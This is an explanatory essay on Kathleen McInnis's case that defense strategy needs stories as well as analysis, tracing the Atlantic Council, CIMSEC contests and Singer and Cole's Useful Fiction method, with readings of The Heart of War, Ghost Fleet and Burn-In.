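# Kathleen McInnis on fiction and imagination in planning for future war

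## Who McInnis is and how defense planners came to use fiction

Kathleen McInnis is a defense analyst and former Pentagon official who argues that strategists need stories and creative work as well as analysis. Others in her field have done something similar. Since about 2014, novelists, military officers and think-tank researchers in the United States and allied countries have written stories and graphic novels about hypothetical wars, many of them involving artificial intelligence and robots. Armed forces have paid for some of this work. The best-known of these writers are P.W. Singer, an analyst of war and technology, and August Cole, a former defense industry reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*. McInnis's documented connection with them is thin, and she has spent most of her career on ordinary policy analysis.

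### McInnis's career

From 2001 to 2003 McInnis was a researcher in the UK House of Commons, where she worked on NATO, the European Union and political-military relations between Britain and the United States. She then spent two years at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, analyzing American nuclear weapons strategy and European security. CSIS (2022) dates her time in the Office of the Secretary of Defense to 2006–2009. There she worked on NATO's war in Afghanistan, particularly on coordinating American and allied plans. According to an older biography, WGBH's *Kathleen J. McInnis*, she helped prepare American policy for events including two NATO summits and eight meetings of NATO defense ministers.

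In 2010 she co-founded Caerus Associates, a consulting firm, and was its chief operating officer until 2011. She then worked as a research consultant on NATO at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, before joining the Congressional Research Service, where she advised Congress on defense policy, military operations and strategy until 2022. From 2015 to 2022 she was also a nonresident fellow at another Washington think tank, the Atlantic Council. She finished a doctorate in war studies at King's College London in 2017 and published a book in 2019 on why states abandon military coalitions.

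When McInnis says analysis is not enough, she is criticizing a way of working she has practiced for two decades. Her creative record is shorter. It includes a 2018 novel, *The Heart of War*; a contribution to *Strategy Strikes Back*, a 2018 collection that uses *Star Wars* to discuss modern conflict; and courses on creativity and statecraft at Syracuse University's Maxwell School.

McInnis returned to CSIS in April 2022 as a senior fellow and director of its Smart Women, Smart Power Initiative, which promotes women's expertise in foreign policy and security. CSIS now lists her as the initiative's former director. She looked back on her time leading it in *A Fresh Perspective on National Security Policy*, a CSIS podcast episode from October 24, 2025.

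### The failure of imagination

The problem that fiction is supposed to solve is usually called a failure of imagination. The phrase comes from the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, and concluded that the "most important failure" leading to them was "one of imagination". ML Cavanaugh, an Army officer who co-edited *Strategy Strikes Back*, quoted that finding in *Can science fiction help us prepare for 21st-century warfare?*, a 2018 Los Angeles Times op-ed urging the military to hire novelists and screenwriters. McInnis used the phrase in a 2020 essay, according to the Atlantic Council's *McInnis writes article on strategy and the arts in Foreign Policy*, and Cole used it in 2025 while discussing strategic surprise on the podcast Building the Base.

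A failure of imagination, in this sense, means being surprised by an event because nobody took the possibility seriously, even though the relevant facts were available. Cavanaugh recounts that intelligence officials knew before 2001 that someone could use an airliner as a weapon, and that they got the idea from Tom Clancy's thriller *Debt of Honor* (1994). In the novel, a pilot crashes an airliner into the Capitol and kills much of the American leadership.

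Cavanaugh offers this as a reason to take novelists seriously, and Clancy did publish the idea before the attack. But the example fits poorly with the view that the government was short of ideas, because officials had already met this one in a best-selling book and the attack still surprised them. To help, fiction has to get people with authority to treat a possibility as something that might really happen, and Clancy's novel apparently did not do that.

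In December 2014, Mathew Burrows gave two reasons why planners find it so hard to imagine a future unlike the present. He had spent 28 years in the CIA and the State Department, the last ten of them at the National Intelligence Council, where he wrote editions of *Global Trends*, the council's long-range outlook. In *Using Fiction to Understand Strategy and the Future*, Burrows (2014) pointed out that there are no hard facts about the future, so analysts work from current trends, forecasting models and historical analogies. All of these start from what has already happened. The other reason is psychological. Burrows quoted the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought that people find the idea of a different future so repugnant that they resist acting on it. Forecasting only small changes from the present therefore fits both the available evidence and what readers would prefer.

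The council had tried to get around this by including short descriptions of surprising futures in *Global Trends*, which Burrows and his colleagues wrote as invented exchanges between leaders or as news reports from years ahead. Burrows came to think that these did not work, because two or three pages were too few to make a very different world recognizable to a reader. He had also noticed, in years of briefing officials, that most wanted the story first and the analysis afterwards, and only a tiny minority were comfortable starting from an abstract claim and working down to cases.

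Burrows gave a third of his book, *The Future Declassified*, to fiction. One of its four stories follows Jamil Khoury, a Lebanese doctor who wakes up to find that he has been a pawn in a plot by Israeli and Saudi leaders to bomb Iran. In the story, Iran signs a nuclear agreement and becomes respectable, and Washington opens an embassy in Tehran. Israel and Saudi Arabia fear that they are losing American favor, suspect that Iran has kept its nuclear ambitions, and go to war. Burrows wanted to warn policymakers that even a good deal could upset a delicate balance and make war more likely, when an analyst following the trend would have expected the opposite.

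A paragraph can describe that route, as the last one did, but Khoury gives readers somebody to follow. He is a Maronite Christian who could not marry the Moroccan Jewish woman he loved, and his frustration with his life leads him into spying. Burrows believed that readers would grasp the region's divisions through him. Burrows drew on his experience of what officials listen to, which he is well placed to describe, but he offered no evidence on whether officials who had read about Khoury would have judged Iran any better.

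### Stories, scenarios and wargames

Planners already had other tools for thinking about the future, and the overlapping terms can be confusing. A *scenario* describes one possible future and is used to test plans, not as a forecast. A *wargame* is an exercise in which players make decisions for opposing sides and see the consequences under set rules. *Useful fiction* means stories based on research and written to help officials think about a real problem; it is also the name of the company Singer and Cole run. *FICINT*, short for "fictional intelligence", is Cole's name for fiction that combines invented scenes with researched facts and trends. The last two terms cover much the same stories, and Useful Fiction calls its own method FICINT. Many of the stories involve *autonomy*, the ability of a machine, such as a drone, to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one.

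In 2020, Dmitry Filipoff's *Fiction Contest Week* excerpted several stories, including "Petrel", by Dylan Phillips-Levine and Trevor Phillips-Levine. In the story, the US Navy has run short of pilots and uses a submarine-hunting AI as a co-pilot. During an exercise, the AI manages the rest of the crew better than the human pilot does.

To examine the same future with a scenario, planners would write half a page stating that AI now does the co-pilot's work, then check which of their plans for training, crewing and basing would fail. In a wargame, one player would command the aircraft and another the submarines. The first player would have to decide how far to trust Petrel, and the opponent could exploit a bad decision.

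In the story, the writers have already decided what the machine does and how the crew responds, so the reader makes no decisions. The reader accepts those events for twenty minutes, sees them from inside the aircraft, and afterwards considers whether the Navy's present assumptions would survive them. A story is easy to use because anyone can read it alone, without umpires or a free week. But nobody challenges the writers' choices as they would in a wargame, where an opposing player would look for ways to make the AI fail.

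In practice, people mix these tools. The scenarios in *Global Trends* were already small pieces of fiction, and Useful Fiction's *Full Content for LLMs* advertises services that include stories to frame tabletop exercises and scenario planning.

The name FICINT could mislead readers. It follows the pattern of the abbreviations that intelligence agencies use for their sources, such as OSINT for open-source intelligence (information from publicly available material). Cavanaugh noted in the Los Angeles Times that the government files useful information from novels and films under OSINT. But an intelligence report normally presents what somebody has found out about the world. A FICINT story combines researched facts that were already available with invented scenes, so anything it adds comes from how it arranges them.

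Supporters of the arrangement also disagree, or at least speak differently, about its purpose. Cavanaugh wanted creative experts to help "foresee the next major attack on America", and he thought science-fiction writers were uniquely good at anticipating events. Singer set a more modest aim when Defense One (2026), a defense news outlet, launched a column of stories by him and Cole, calling them "not predictions, but tools for better thinking". Cavanaugh's aim clearly fails if the next attack looks nothing like the story, as it may. Singer's aim is easier to defend because a wrong prediction doesn't count against it, but that also makes it much harder to test.

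### From a think-tank project to fiction contests

Defense planners' first attempts to use fiction were improvised. After September 11, the Pentagon asked two dozen Hollywood writers and directors to speculate about attacks nobody had anticipated. Seventeen years later, Cavanaugh still described the government's use of fiction as a series of one-off efforts.

A steadier effort began in 2014, when the Atlantic Council set up its Art of Future Warfare project to seek insight into coming conflicts from creative and narrative work. Cole directed the project from its start through 2017, according to *August Cole*, his biography at the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Burrows headed the council's Strategic Foresight Initiative when he published his case for fiction in December 2014. Singer and Cole's novel *Ghost Fleet* followed in 2015. By 2016 General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff,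 was saying publicly that the Army paid close attention to science fiction, and by 2018 Cavanaugh was crediting Cole with coining FICINT.

The armed forces and the groups around them then began producing their own stories. Andrew Liptak, in *How the US military uses sci-fi to imagine the future of war*, describes the Army's "science fiction prototypes", including a 71-page graphic novel about information warfare that the Army Cyber Institute at West Point made with Arizona State University. The Marine Corps' Krulak Center released *Destination: Unknown*, a graphic novel of short stories about future war.

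Contests brought in many more writers. In 2020 the Center for International Maritime Security, or CIMSEC, and the U.S. Naval Institute invited anyone to submit a story of 1,000 to 5,000 words about the future of security at sea. The first prize was $500, and the judges read the entries without the authors' names. The contest drew 122 stories, a record for CIMSEC. A retired Marine sergeant major, Mike Burke, and an Army major, Nicholas Nethery, won with "Crowdfunded", in which civilians anywhere can watch combat live. Several of the other stories that Filipoff excerpted are about autonomous machines. Ben Plotkin wrote about the Navy's first fully autonomous submarine. In Jacob Parakilas's "Prisoner of the Shallows", a machine under interrogation searches its database of books and popular culture for interrogation scenes to work out how interrogations go.

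One strength of the contests is that these writers have professional knowledge and write about problems they may have to face. The rules did not ask for foresight, though. When a reader asked whether the judges wanted technology or character, CIMSEC's president, Jimmy Drennan, replied that they would choose on the quality of the writing. A prize therefore shows that a panel of novelists thought a story was good, not that anyone thought its events likely or checked its technology. The partners ran the contest again the next year and in 2022, when the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Challenge* invited authors to ask "What if?"

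A trade in commissioned fiction grew up alongside the contests. Liptak reports in *Here's a free military science fiction anthology* that Singer and Cole have run Useful Fiction since 2020. The introduction to *Stories From Tomorrow*, a 2023 collection from Dstl, the British defense ministry's research laboratory, lists a NATO command, US Special Operations Command and the Australian Defence College among the organizations that have commissioned such projects. Clients have a large say in the problem a commissioned collection addresses, whereas contest entrants choose their own. The Dstl stories, for example, were meant to convey the laboratory's own research through characters. The trade continues, and Singer's *Useful Fiction* lists a piece for Special Operations Command from June 2026.

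### McInnis's link to the movement

The company Useful Fiction lists McInnis last among the many people in what it describes as a network of creators, thinkers and artists. The list also includes the science-fiction writer Ken Liu and Admiral John Richardson, a former head of the US Navy. McInnis's three-sentence biography covers her novel and her work at CSIS, the Pentagon and the House of Commons, and still calls her director of the Smart Women, Smart Power Initiative. It names no story or project that she wrote for the company. Most of the other biographies don't mention any work for the company either, so she may have written something for it, but the listing alone shows only that Useful Fiction counts her as part of its network.

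Her career also overlapped with those of its founders and allies elsewhere. She was a fellow at the Atlantic Council during the last years of Cole's project there, though the dates alone don't show that she took part. CIMSEC's 2020 panel of "military novelists" included a Kathleen McGinnis, spelled with a *g*, alongside Cole and Singer, and Filipoff's *Fiction Contest Week Kicks Off on CIMSEC* lists the same panel for the following year. This may well be McInnis, who had published a novel about the Pentagon in 2018, but CIMSEC gave only the name.

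## McInnis's argument that strategy needs stories as well as analysis

McInnis made her case in "Strategists Have Forgotten the Power of Stories", an essay that *Foreign Policy* published on May 19, 2020. She had been working toward it since at least April 2014, when she began editing Art of War, a series on the website War on the Rocks about what the creative arts can teach people who run foreign and defense policy. That November, in an editor's note above Cole's *America's Overlooked Strategic Asset* (2014), the site announced a partnership with his project at the Atlantic Council and pointed readers to the Art of War blog. McInnis took part in Cole's project at least once, in July 2015, when she joined him and Singer on a panel about *Ghost Fleet*. According to the Atlantic Council, she told the audience that literature and art were the "natural intellectual playgrounds of statesmen" and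 that fiction could get governments out of a "circular thought rut".

According to the Atlantic Council's summary, the 2020 essay argues that some problems in international security are "wicked" and that overly quantitative approaches are not enough to deal with them. It says decision-makers also need creative instincts and intuition to avoid failures of imagination and develop strategies that work. McInnis uses the Greek words *logos* for analytic reasoning and *mythos* for story, intuition and creativity. OnFiction's *Karen Armstrong on Myth* (2009) explains that the words themselves simply mean rationality and story.

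### Why numbers are not enough

In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber popularized the term *wicked problem* for a problem with no agreed definition and no final solution. Calculating how much fuel an armored division needs for a week is difficult, but planners agree on what would count as an answer and can check it afterwards. Stabilizing Afghanistan is a wicked problem. An official who thinks the trouble is terrorism will want to count attacks, while one who blames corrupt government will want to count honest judges, and more data on either won't show which official has defined the problem correctly. They also can't try one policy, reset the country and try the other. American defense officials were already using the term by the time McInnis wrote, and Furnier, Grant and Trew (2020) point to its explicit use in official documents.

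McInnis (2014) had already described the wars after September 11 this way in *Art of War*, without using that name. She wrote that such problems can be managed and fought against, but "never decisively dealt with".

This part of her argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that strategy needs stories. History, anthropology and knowledge of a country's politics are all forms of analysis, and none of them depends much on numbers. An official who accepts that statistics won't settle what to do about Afghanistan could reasonably consult a historian instead of a novelist. McInnis still has to show that stories do something that careful argument does not.

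### What stories add

McInnis argues that stories free people from method. She wrote in 2014 that science and logic can establish the facts, while stories give us "methodologically unbound space" in which to interpret them. She used nearly the same words in America Reads' *What is Kathleen J. McInnis reading?* (2018), saying that the complexity of world politics had led her to fiction as a "different, non-methodologically bound way" of understanding it.

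An analyst writing about an insurgency has to choose what to measure, cite evidence for each claim and mostly stay inside one discipline. A novelist can put a presidential speech, a frightened sergeant and a feud over a well into one chapter without explaining how to measure any of them. But readers then have no method for checking whether the novelist has connected them correctly.

McInnis's 2014 column shows how she uses this freedom. It compares the United States in Iraq and Afghanistan with Kaylie, a character in *Oculus*, a horror film released a week earlier. Kaylie sets out to prove that a mirror caused the killings that destroyed her family. She has researched it for years. She films it and herself with several cameras, stocks up on food and water, and builds in backup systems in case the mirror distorts what she sees. The mirror distorts it anyway, and she destroys the people she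 loves. McInnis argues that Americans had read about earlier Soviet and British occupations but decided that they themselves were different. They mistook their own assumptions for knowledge of what Iraqis and Afghans thought, while Pakistani agents worked to manipulate what Americans saw in Afghanistan.

An ordinary review of the wars could have produced most of the lessons McInnis draws, such as setting clear objectives and learning from other people's mistakes. The film adds an intelligent, sympathetic person who makes such mistakes. A planner who is proud of being thorough might recognize herself in Kaylie more readily than in a bullet point about hubris. But McInnis chose the film after the wars had gone wrong, when she knew which lessons she wanted. In 2002, a supporter of invading Iraq could have cast Saddam Hussein as the mirror and concluded from the same plot that someone should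 have smashed it years before.

The column is also hard to reconcile with the claim that creativity prevents failures of imagination. In it, McInnis wrote of the September 11 attacks that "no one could have predicted the event". If so, more imagination would not have helped, and the 9/11 Commission misdiagnosed the failure. In 2014 she mainly wanted stories to help people interpret what had already happened. By 2020 she was also recommending them as protection against surprise, a stronger claim that needs different evidence.

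A column from two days earlier, which introduced the series, suggests how stories might affect a reader's thinking. Strategic Study India (2014) reposted its opening without a byline, but McInnis presumably wrote it, since she edited the series. She recalls that the Army and Marine Corps' counterinsurgency manual, published shortly before the "surge" of American troops into Iraq, included paradoxes such as "the more force you use, the less secure you may be". She compares these to koans, the counterintuitive puzzles of Zen Buddhism. A commander who has learned to answer every attack with more force has to stop and ask when that would make things worse. She cites Karen Armstrong, a historian of religion, for the idea that myths work in a similar way.

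Armstrong only partly supports McInnis. In *The Battle for God*, excerpted on BookBrowse, she writes that people once thought it dangerous to confuse the two kinds of thinking, and that they were not supposed to "make mythos the basis of a pragmatic policy". Her example is the First Crusade. Pope Urban II planned it in 1095 for practical reasons, to stop Europe's knights from fighting one another and to extend his church's power, and myth became mixed up in it later.

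McInnis can reply that she wants mythos alongside logos, not in place of it. But her own account of the war on terror suggests that the danger is real. President Bush gave the country a powerful story of good at war with evil. McInnis blames that rhetoric for military objectives nobody could achieve, because an army can defeat an adversary but not a tactic like terrorism. So American leaders in 2001 had plenty of mythos, and it took analysis to see what was wrong with it.

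### The commander's glance, Troy and COVID-19

McInnis also thinks creativity improves the strategist's own judgment. The *coup d'oeil*, French for a glance, is a commander's ability to grasp a situation at once. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, counted it as part of genius in war, where commanders rarely have time to work everything out. "Finely tuned intuitive and creative senses are essential to cultivating the coup d'oeil", McInnis writes, adding that this is why we speak of the art of war.

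Clausewitz only partly supports McInnis's argument. The Modern War Institute at West Point cites his remark that the Muse of the poet and painter is at work in war too, but in *On War* he was writing about the ability to picture terrain. He ended the same chapter by saying that he would sooner trust an inquiring mind with a war than a creative one. Experience also seems a more obvious way to learn quick judgment, since an officer who has seen forty ambushes will probably recognize the next. Stories could add to the cases an officer knows, particularly for kinds of war that nobody has fought yet, but a badly researched story would teach the wrong reflexes.

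One of the essay's examples is the Trojan War. In a passage that the audio service Curio quotes, McInnis writes that the war's "long shadow" is a reminder that "creative methodologies are essential components" of foreign and security policy. The obvious connection is the wooden horse. In the Small Wars Journal's retelling, the Greeks besieged the city for ten years without breaking in, then switched to unconventional tactics. The "long shadow" could equally be the story itself, which people have read for nearly three thousand years. Troy illustrates her point but is weaker as evidence, because the horse belongs to a legend, where a poet can make any trick succeed. Moreover, in Virgil's version, the Trojans drag the horse inside because a Greek agent has told them a persuasive story about it.

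In the same passage, McInnis cites COVID-19 as a reason for urgency, writing that it was ravaging "an already complicated world" and so we would need every tool available. The pandemic fits the definition of a wicked problem well. In May 2020 epidemiologists could estimate how far closing schools would slow infections, but no model could determine how much lost schooling a government should accept to prevent a death. A story could show what closing schools or keeping them open would be like for a family or a hospital, though the government would still have to weigh the two.

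Katherine Voyles, a writer on national security and culture with a doctorate in English, raised a different difficulty in *Plague Stories Are Cold Comfort*, published in War on the Rocks. Lawrence Wright's pandemic novel *The End of October* offered a complete story in April 2020, when its readers were still in the middle of a real pandemic. Voyles values fiction because it makes people want to know what comes next, and she points out that a detective novel keeps the reader revising guesses as new information arrives. But wicked problems by definition have no end, so a strategist used to well-plotted novels might expect a resolution that neither Afghanistan nor a pandemic will provide.

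### *The Heart of War* as a worked example

McInnis's novel shows more fully what a story can do that a report can't. Heather Reilly, an anti-war activist whose brother died fighting the Taliban, takes a Pentagon job to pay off her student loans, expecting to work on a peace plan for Afghanistan. The job disappears on her first day, and she ends up in an office that deals with Russia, a country she knows little about, under Ariane Fletcher, the "Wicked Witch of the Pentagon".

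Fletcher's office wants to make Moldova the centerpiece of American efforts to counter Russian expansion, an idea that Reilly at first finds laughable. Acolytes of War's *Inside the Puzzle Palace* describes how the proposal comes to look like a possible policy as it passes among Pentagon offices, the State Department and foreign allies. It also becomes a poker chip for ambitious officials. In the reviewer's reading, every idea in this Pentagon needs powerful advocates to win, whatever its merits.

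Wong (2019), in *Bureaucrats in the Defense Department*, compares the novel with academic explanations of why bureaucracies are slow. In these accounts, bureaucracies need agreement from many offices and, without profits as a measure of success, tend to judge work by whether staff followed the process. Wong, a RAND researcher who had worked at Marine Corps headquarters, remembers that each of his policy papers traveled with a yellow routing sheet containing dozens of signature blocks. In the novel, Reilly and her mentor win support with a box of doughnut holes. When colleagues mock Reilly's detailed talking points for the secretary of defense, she takes an old, approved set and changes the name of the country.

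In another scene, Reilly accidentally demolishes an influential staffer's idea in front of a four-star general, who invites her to present her own proposal. Fletcher then forces her to present one she doesn't believe in. An official account of that second meeting would probably list the options and the arguments for each, but not that Reilly thought the plan she recommended was wrong, since she would have every reason not to write that down. A reader of the novel learns that capable, well-meaning people can make a bad decision and still leave behind a normal set of papers.

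Wong explained the theory in a few paragraphs, so nobody has to read a novel to learn it, but the novel may make the moment easier to recognize when it comes. Wong recognized much of Reilly's experience as his own, which is some evidence that McInnis portrayed it accurately. McInnis told Military Press, in *'Heart of War' takes readers inside Pentagon*, that Fletcher was a composite of several women she or her friends had encountered. But an author also decides who wins the arguments, and Wong notes that the flaw Reilly spots in front of the general would be obvious to anyone who had passed high school world history.

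Readers who know the Pentagon can also draw different conclusions from the book. In *Murphy's Law and Learning to Love the Pentagon*, Webb (2018) writes that she would like to give it to every new young employee on her defense contract. She thinks that many young civilians, like Reilly, arrive without having faced the moral decision to work in defense. Wong also cites Reilly but disagrees with Webb.

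The reviewer at Acolytes of War, a former Army officer who never served in the Pentagon, found the book entertaining but its messages mixed. Reilly wins an executive post with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the strength of two memos, within six weeks by the reviewer's count, and an admiring colonel tells her she has consistently been "the best analyst in the room". Her fast rise through good ideas undercuts the Moldova plot, in which good ideas need patrons and luck. The reviewer also thinks the novel is a little "pie-eyed" about the system, because it presents the hazing as useful toughening and the bureaucracy as an ingenious set of checks and balances. A critic could use the same scenes as evidence that insiders run Washington for themselves, which is not at all what McInnis intends.

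McInnis has discussed the book and the ideas behind it on several podcasts. On The Dead Prussian (2019), she talked about how fiction and creative practices can help people understand national security and policymaking. The Un-Diplomatic Podcast's *Writing National Security Fiction* covered her creative process and "the importance of storytelling in an analytical world". She also talked about the novel in *Kathleen McInnis Discusses "The Heart of War"* (2019), for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The National Security Institute's *Episode 7*, from her time as a program director at CSIS, covered Pentagon bureaucracy, moral dilemmas in war and women's position in defense.

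### The argument from empathy

Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, published a different case for fiction a month before McInnis's essay. In *To Prepare for a Crisis, Read Fiction* (CNAS, 2020), he observes that people in his field often turn to Thucydides, Machiavelli and Kissinger but seldom to Tolstoy, Mishima or Achebe. He argues that each academic discipline offers one perspective on the world, and that only fiction takes readers inside other minds and gives them experience they could never otherwise have. Officials then draw on that experience when they have to decide quickly in a crisis.

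Fontaine mainly wants officials to understand people better, whereas McInnis wants them to think more inventively. Both aims appear in McInnis's column on *Oculus*, where the Americans' central mistake is to assume that Afghans and Iraqis think as Americans do. But an official could follow Fontaine's advice by reading more novels and still be quite unimaginative. McInnis would want officials to bring creativity into their own decisions as well.

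Others have since made the argument from empathy directly to strategists. The Strategy Bridge's *Ozymandias in the Situation Room* (2022) says that great powers are prone to narcissism, and that strategists who "live in the skin of another" through stories can better judge what their state can do. Hinck and Cullen report that critics of strategic empathy find the concept vague and fear that it leads to overly sentimental policy. Its defenders answer that states without it miscalculate and drift into spirals of conflict.

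It also matters who writes the story. Jamil Khoury, the Lebanese doctor in Burrows's story, thinks what Burrows, a former American intelligence official, supposed such a man would think. A reader in Washington may finish the story more confident about the Middle East without knowing any more about the people who live there, and a Lebanese novelist would be a safer guide to them.

### Applying the argument to a new technology

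McInnis's argument is about strategy in general, so applying it to a particular technology requires inference. Analysts could measure, for example, how often a drone that chooses its own targets hits the right ones, what it costs and how many operators it replaces. But they could not settle by measurement whether the main problem is a shortage of pilots, the speed of the enemy's weapons or the risk that nobody will answer for a mistaken strike. Officials would disagree about that, which would make the drone a wicked problem in McInnis's sense. Her novel suggests that the decision to buy it might also depend on which offices had staked their reputations on it.

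A story could follow a lieutenant who has watched a drone choose correctly two hundred times and now has eight seconds to overrule it. Gaines (2024), in *Stories That Win Wars*, describes storytelling as developing a plan, the plot, to explore hypothetical situations. Working through this plot would raise the question of whether the lieutenant still checks the drone's choices, which a table of its error rates would not show. The writer would have to guess the answer, but researchers could then test that guess with real lieutenants in a simulator.

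## How Singer and Cole write researched fiction about war, AI and robots

McInnis likes stories partly because they free people from method, but P.W. Singer and August Cole have written down a method for creating them. In *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, a 2020 article for the Canadian military, they explain why they think officials will act on a story after ignoring a report, and what rules keep the story grounded in fact. They compare their work to blending spinach into a child's fruit smoothie, with research as the spinach.

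### Why officials might act on a story

Cole and Singer think an invented character can guide readers through an unfamiliar subject. A minister with no technical background could read every word of a long paper on military AI and still be unable to relate it to her own experience. Their example of a story that helps is "Automated Valor", which Cole wrote for the British Army about land warfare about twenty years in the future. It opens with a 24-year-old driving an infantry fighting vehicle under attack. Readers learn that Britain has radically changed its citizenship rules, that NATO may be finished, and that China and European countries are in conflict in Africa. They also see what it is like to lead a few soldiers in combat when AI is everywhere.

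Cole and Singer also think that understanding a danger is seldom enough to make people act, and that they act because they feel something. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan American group, finished a 182-page report on cybersecurity and worried that officials would ignore it, as they had ignored reports on terrorism before September 11. So it replaced the usual preface with a short story, "A Warning From Tomorrow", about a congressional staffer who has to draft legislation after massive cyberattacks on Washington. Real staffers who opened the report would first read about someone with their own job dealing with a disaster, and then read proposals for preventing it.

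Their last reason is that people finish stories and recommend them to friends, which they rarely do with white papers. Cole told Building the Base that clients' staff read much of his company's work on weekends.

This point about attention is the most convincing of the three because it assumes only that a report has to be read to change anything. The point about emotion is riskier, since a frightening story can push a minister toward a bad policy as easily as a good one. Cole and Singer also write that stories engage both sides of the brain, but so do white papers, and the argument for fiction doesn't need the claim. The smoothie comparison may reveal more than the two writers intended, because a parent knows that spinach is good for the child, while a minister has to trust whoever wrote the story that its ideas are sound.

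### From a client's question to a finished story

A commission starts with a question, which the writer can improve on. According to ClearanceJobs' *NatSec@Work*, US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees the special forces of all the American services, asked Useful Fiction, "What would winning look like?" The writers described a future in which China never invades Taiwan, which is a better answer than one in which American commandos defeat an invasion.

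Singer and Cole next do their research, before they work out any plot. Cole said on Building the Base that they prepared for their first novel by reading Chinese military doctrine and trade-magazine articles on dull subjects such as helicopter transmissions. They also interview specialists for facts, dialogue and small cultural details. Cole and Singer contrast this approach with that of the Hollywood writers whom officials consulted after September 11. By their account, those writers knew nothing about al-Qaeda and produced movie plots.

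Then the writers choose people and places. Someone once told Cole and Singer that he wanted to write a book like their first novel, but about American health care. When they asked who the characters were, he didn't know, and the project went no further. Characters should be people who would plausibly be there, and they should behave realistically. They should also differ from one another, because a single point of view leaves blind spots in the imagined future. The enemy should be competent. Familiar settings help, such as a bar in Hawaii or Washington's Union Station, and small details can replace long explanations. In their second novel, a character wears short sleeves on a sweltering March day, which lets the reader infer that the climate has warmed.

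The strictest rule forbids "vaporware", promised technology that nobody is building. Every machine in the story must already exist or be in development, and hackers can exploit only weaknesses that researchers have already exposed. Stories should also stay within a generation or two of the present, since predictions beyond that amount to magic. Singer repeated both limits on the podcast *PW Singer and the Power of Useful Fiction*. Stories must also include ordinary life, such as traffic, crime and government bureaucracy, and plans have to go wrong, which rules out any story that amounts to "Everything goes according to plan. Good guys win".

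"In development" is broad enough to cover both a drone that will enter service next month and a laboratory project that will never be used. The rule also applies to each machine separately, so a story can follow it throughout and still describe an unlikely combination of successes. If ten systems each worked nine times out of ten, and their failures were independent, all ten would work together only about a third of the time.

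Cole and Singer want fiction writers to cite their sources, as they would in nonfiction. Writers can use notes to credit other people's work and direct curious readers to further reading. A frightening detail is also more frightening when a note shows that it is real. But notes are better at supporting a story's hardware than its characters' decisions, because a source can establish that a navy is testing a missile but not that an admiral would fire it.

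Finally, the client's staff discuss the story or use it in an exercise. Hondo Geurts, a former head of acquisition at SOCOM who co-hosts Building the Base, said his team once turned a hard operational problem into a graphic novel and put it on a wall. People started taking pages down, explaining that the operators could move three times as fast without the three pages they had removed. This is probably the best use of the method, because the readers corrected the story.

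Clients can also write the stories themselves. Engberg-Pedersen (2026), in *Redskab i sikkerhedens tjeneste*, describes a workshop that Singer and Cole ran in Tampa in late summer 2022 for the Joint Special Operations University, SOCOM's school. Forty soldiers invented political and military threats and turned them into short stories. The best were to go into an anthology for American special forces.

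### *Ghost Fleet* and *Burn-In*

*Ghost Fleet* (2015) imagines a third world war that begins when China, allied with Russia, launches a surprise attack on the United States. A new Chinese regime, the Directorate, strikes first in space. The attackers disrupt American satellite communications, neutralize the Navy's nuclear submarines and exploit infected microchips hidden in American weapons, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military*. They then attack Pearl Harbor and occupy Hawaii.

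Cole and Singer took the structure of *Ghost Fleet* from Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising*, which follows a world war from several points of view. *Ghost Fleet* has about seven main characters, and Cole admits that none gets as much depth as a reader might want. But having so many lets the book cover people whom war plans tend to leave out, such as billionaires with their own space companies and hackers like those in Anonymous. About thirty pages of endnotes follow the story.

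Some readers took the novel as a celebration of gadgets. On Building the Base, Cole responded with the example of the rail gun, which fires projectiles with electricity instead of explosives. The rail gun program had been mothballed, and he and Singer gave the weapon a frontline role partly to show how hard such weapons are to make work. When one critic accused them of fetishizing technology, Cole told him that he couldn't have finished the book. The critic may not have finished it, but a reader who sees an abandoned weapon go into battle could reasonably conclude that the Navy should have kept paying for it.

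*Burn-In*, published in May 2020, is about AI and robots in the United States. Automation has put many Americans out of work, and in Kirkus Reviews' summary, nearly a million aggrieved veterans march on Washington. The heroine, Lara Keegan, is an FBI agent who handled combat robots in the Marines. After she stops a jihadist attack on Union Station, the bureau gives her a new partner called TAMS (Tactical Autonomous Mobility System), which the Small Wars Journal review describes as a network-connected humanoid robot. A "burn-in" is a long, hard test of a technology before its owners rely on it, and Keegan has to test TAMS on real cases while teaching it about people. She dislikes it at first but, according to a review from American University, comes to trust it.

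### A flood in Washington

About halfway through *Burn-In*, hackers attack dams, water treatment plants and sewers, and a flood sweeps across the low-lying parts of Washington. Keegan and the robot TAMS work in the aftermath. The FBI is still testing whether TAMS is safe to rely on, but the city needs all the help it can get.

In their introduction to the excerpt in Vice, Singer and Cole note that real water systems are extremely vulnerable to this sort of attack. They treat the flood as a deliberate version of one that hit the city in 1936. They also report that every mention of AI and robotics in the novel, including the scene's robot, has a citation to an actual technology and the plans for it.

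They also researched how poorly government equipment works together. In the novel, FBI agents can wear augmented-reality glasses that draw on face-recognition cameras across the city. The bureau's network doesn't connect well with the Washington police's older equipment, because the two forces have separate budgets and buy equipment differently. After a flood, this could matter more than how clever the robot TAMS is, because its report of a trapped family might never reach the nearest police officer.

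A planner reading the scene could ask whether an agency should use a robot in a disaster before it has passed its tests. The robot might find people whom rescuers would miss, but its first serious mistake could kill somebody, and nobody would be free to supervise it closely. It also depends on a network, which hackers who can open a dam might also be able to break into. The agency could settle much of this beforehand by listing the jobs an untested robot may do, perhaps searching but not moving the injured, and by naming the person who can switch it off.

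The planner could have reached the same list from a one-page scenario, but the novel adds Keegan, who has spent half the book learning what TAMS gets wrong. The agency would lose most of what the test had taught if it sent the robot out with a different officer that night. A planner thinking only about the machine's specifications could easily miss that.

### Commandos and AI in the stories of 2026

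Singer and Cole began "Fictional Intelligence", a monthly column for Defense One, in February 2026. "The Quantum Curtain" followed in March, and the column was still running in September, when they published *Cold comfort*, about a Polish naval commando who enters a bar (Singer and Cole, 2026).

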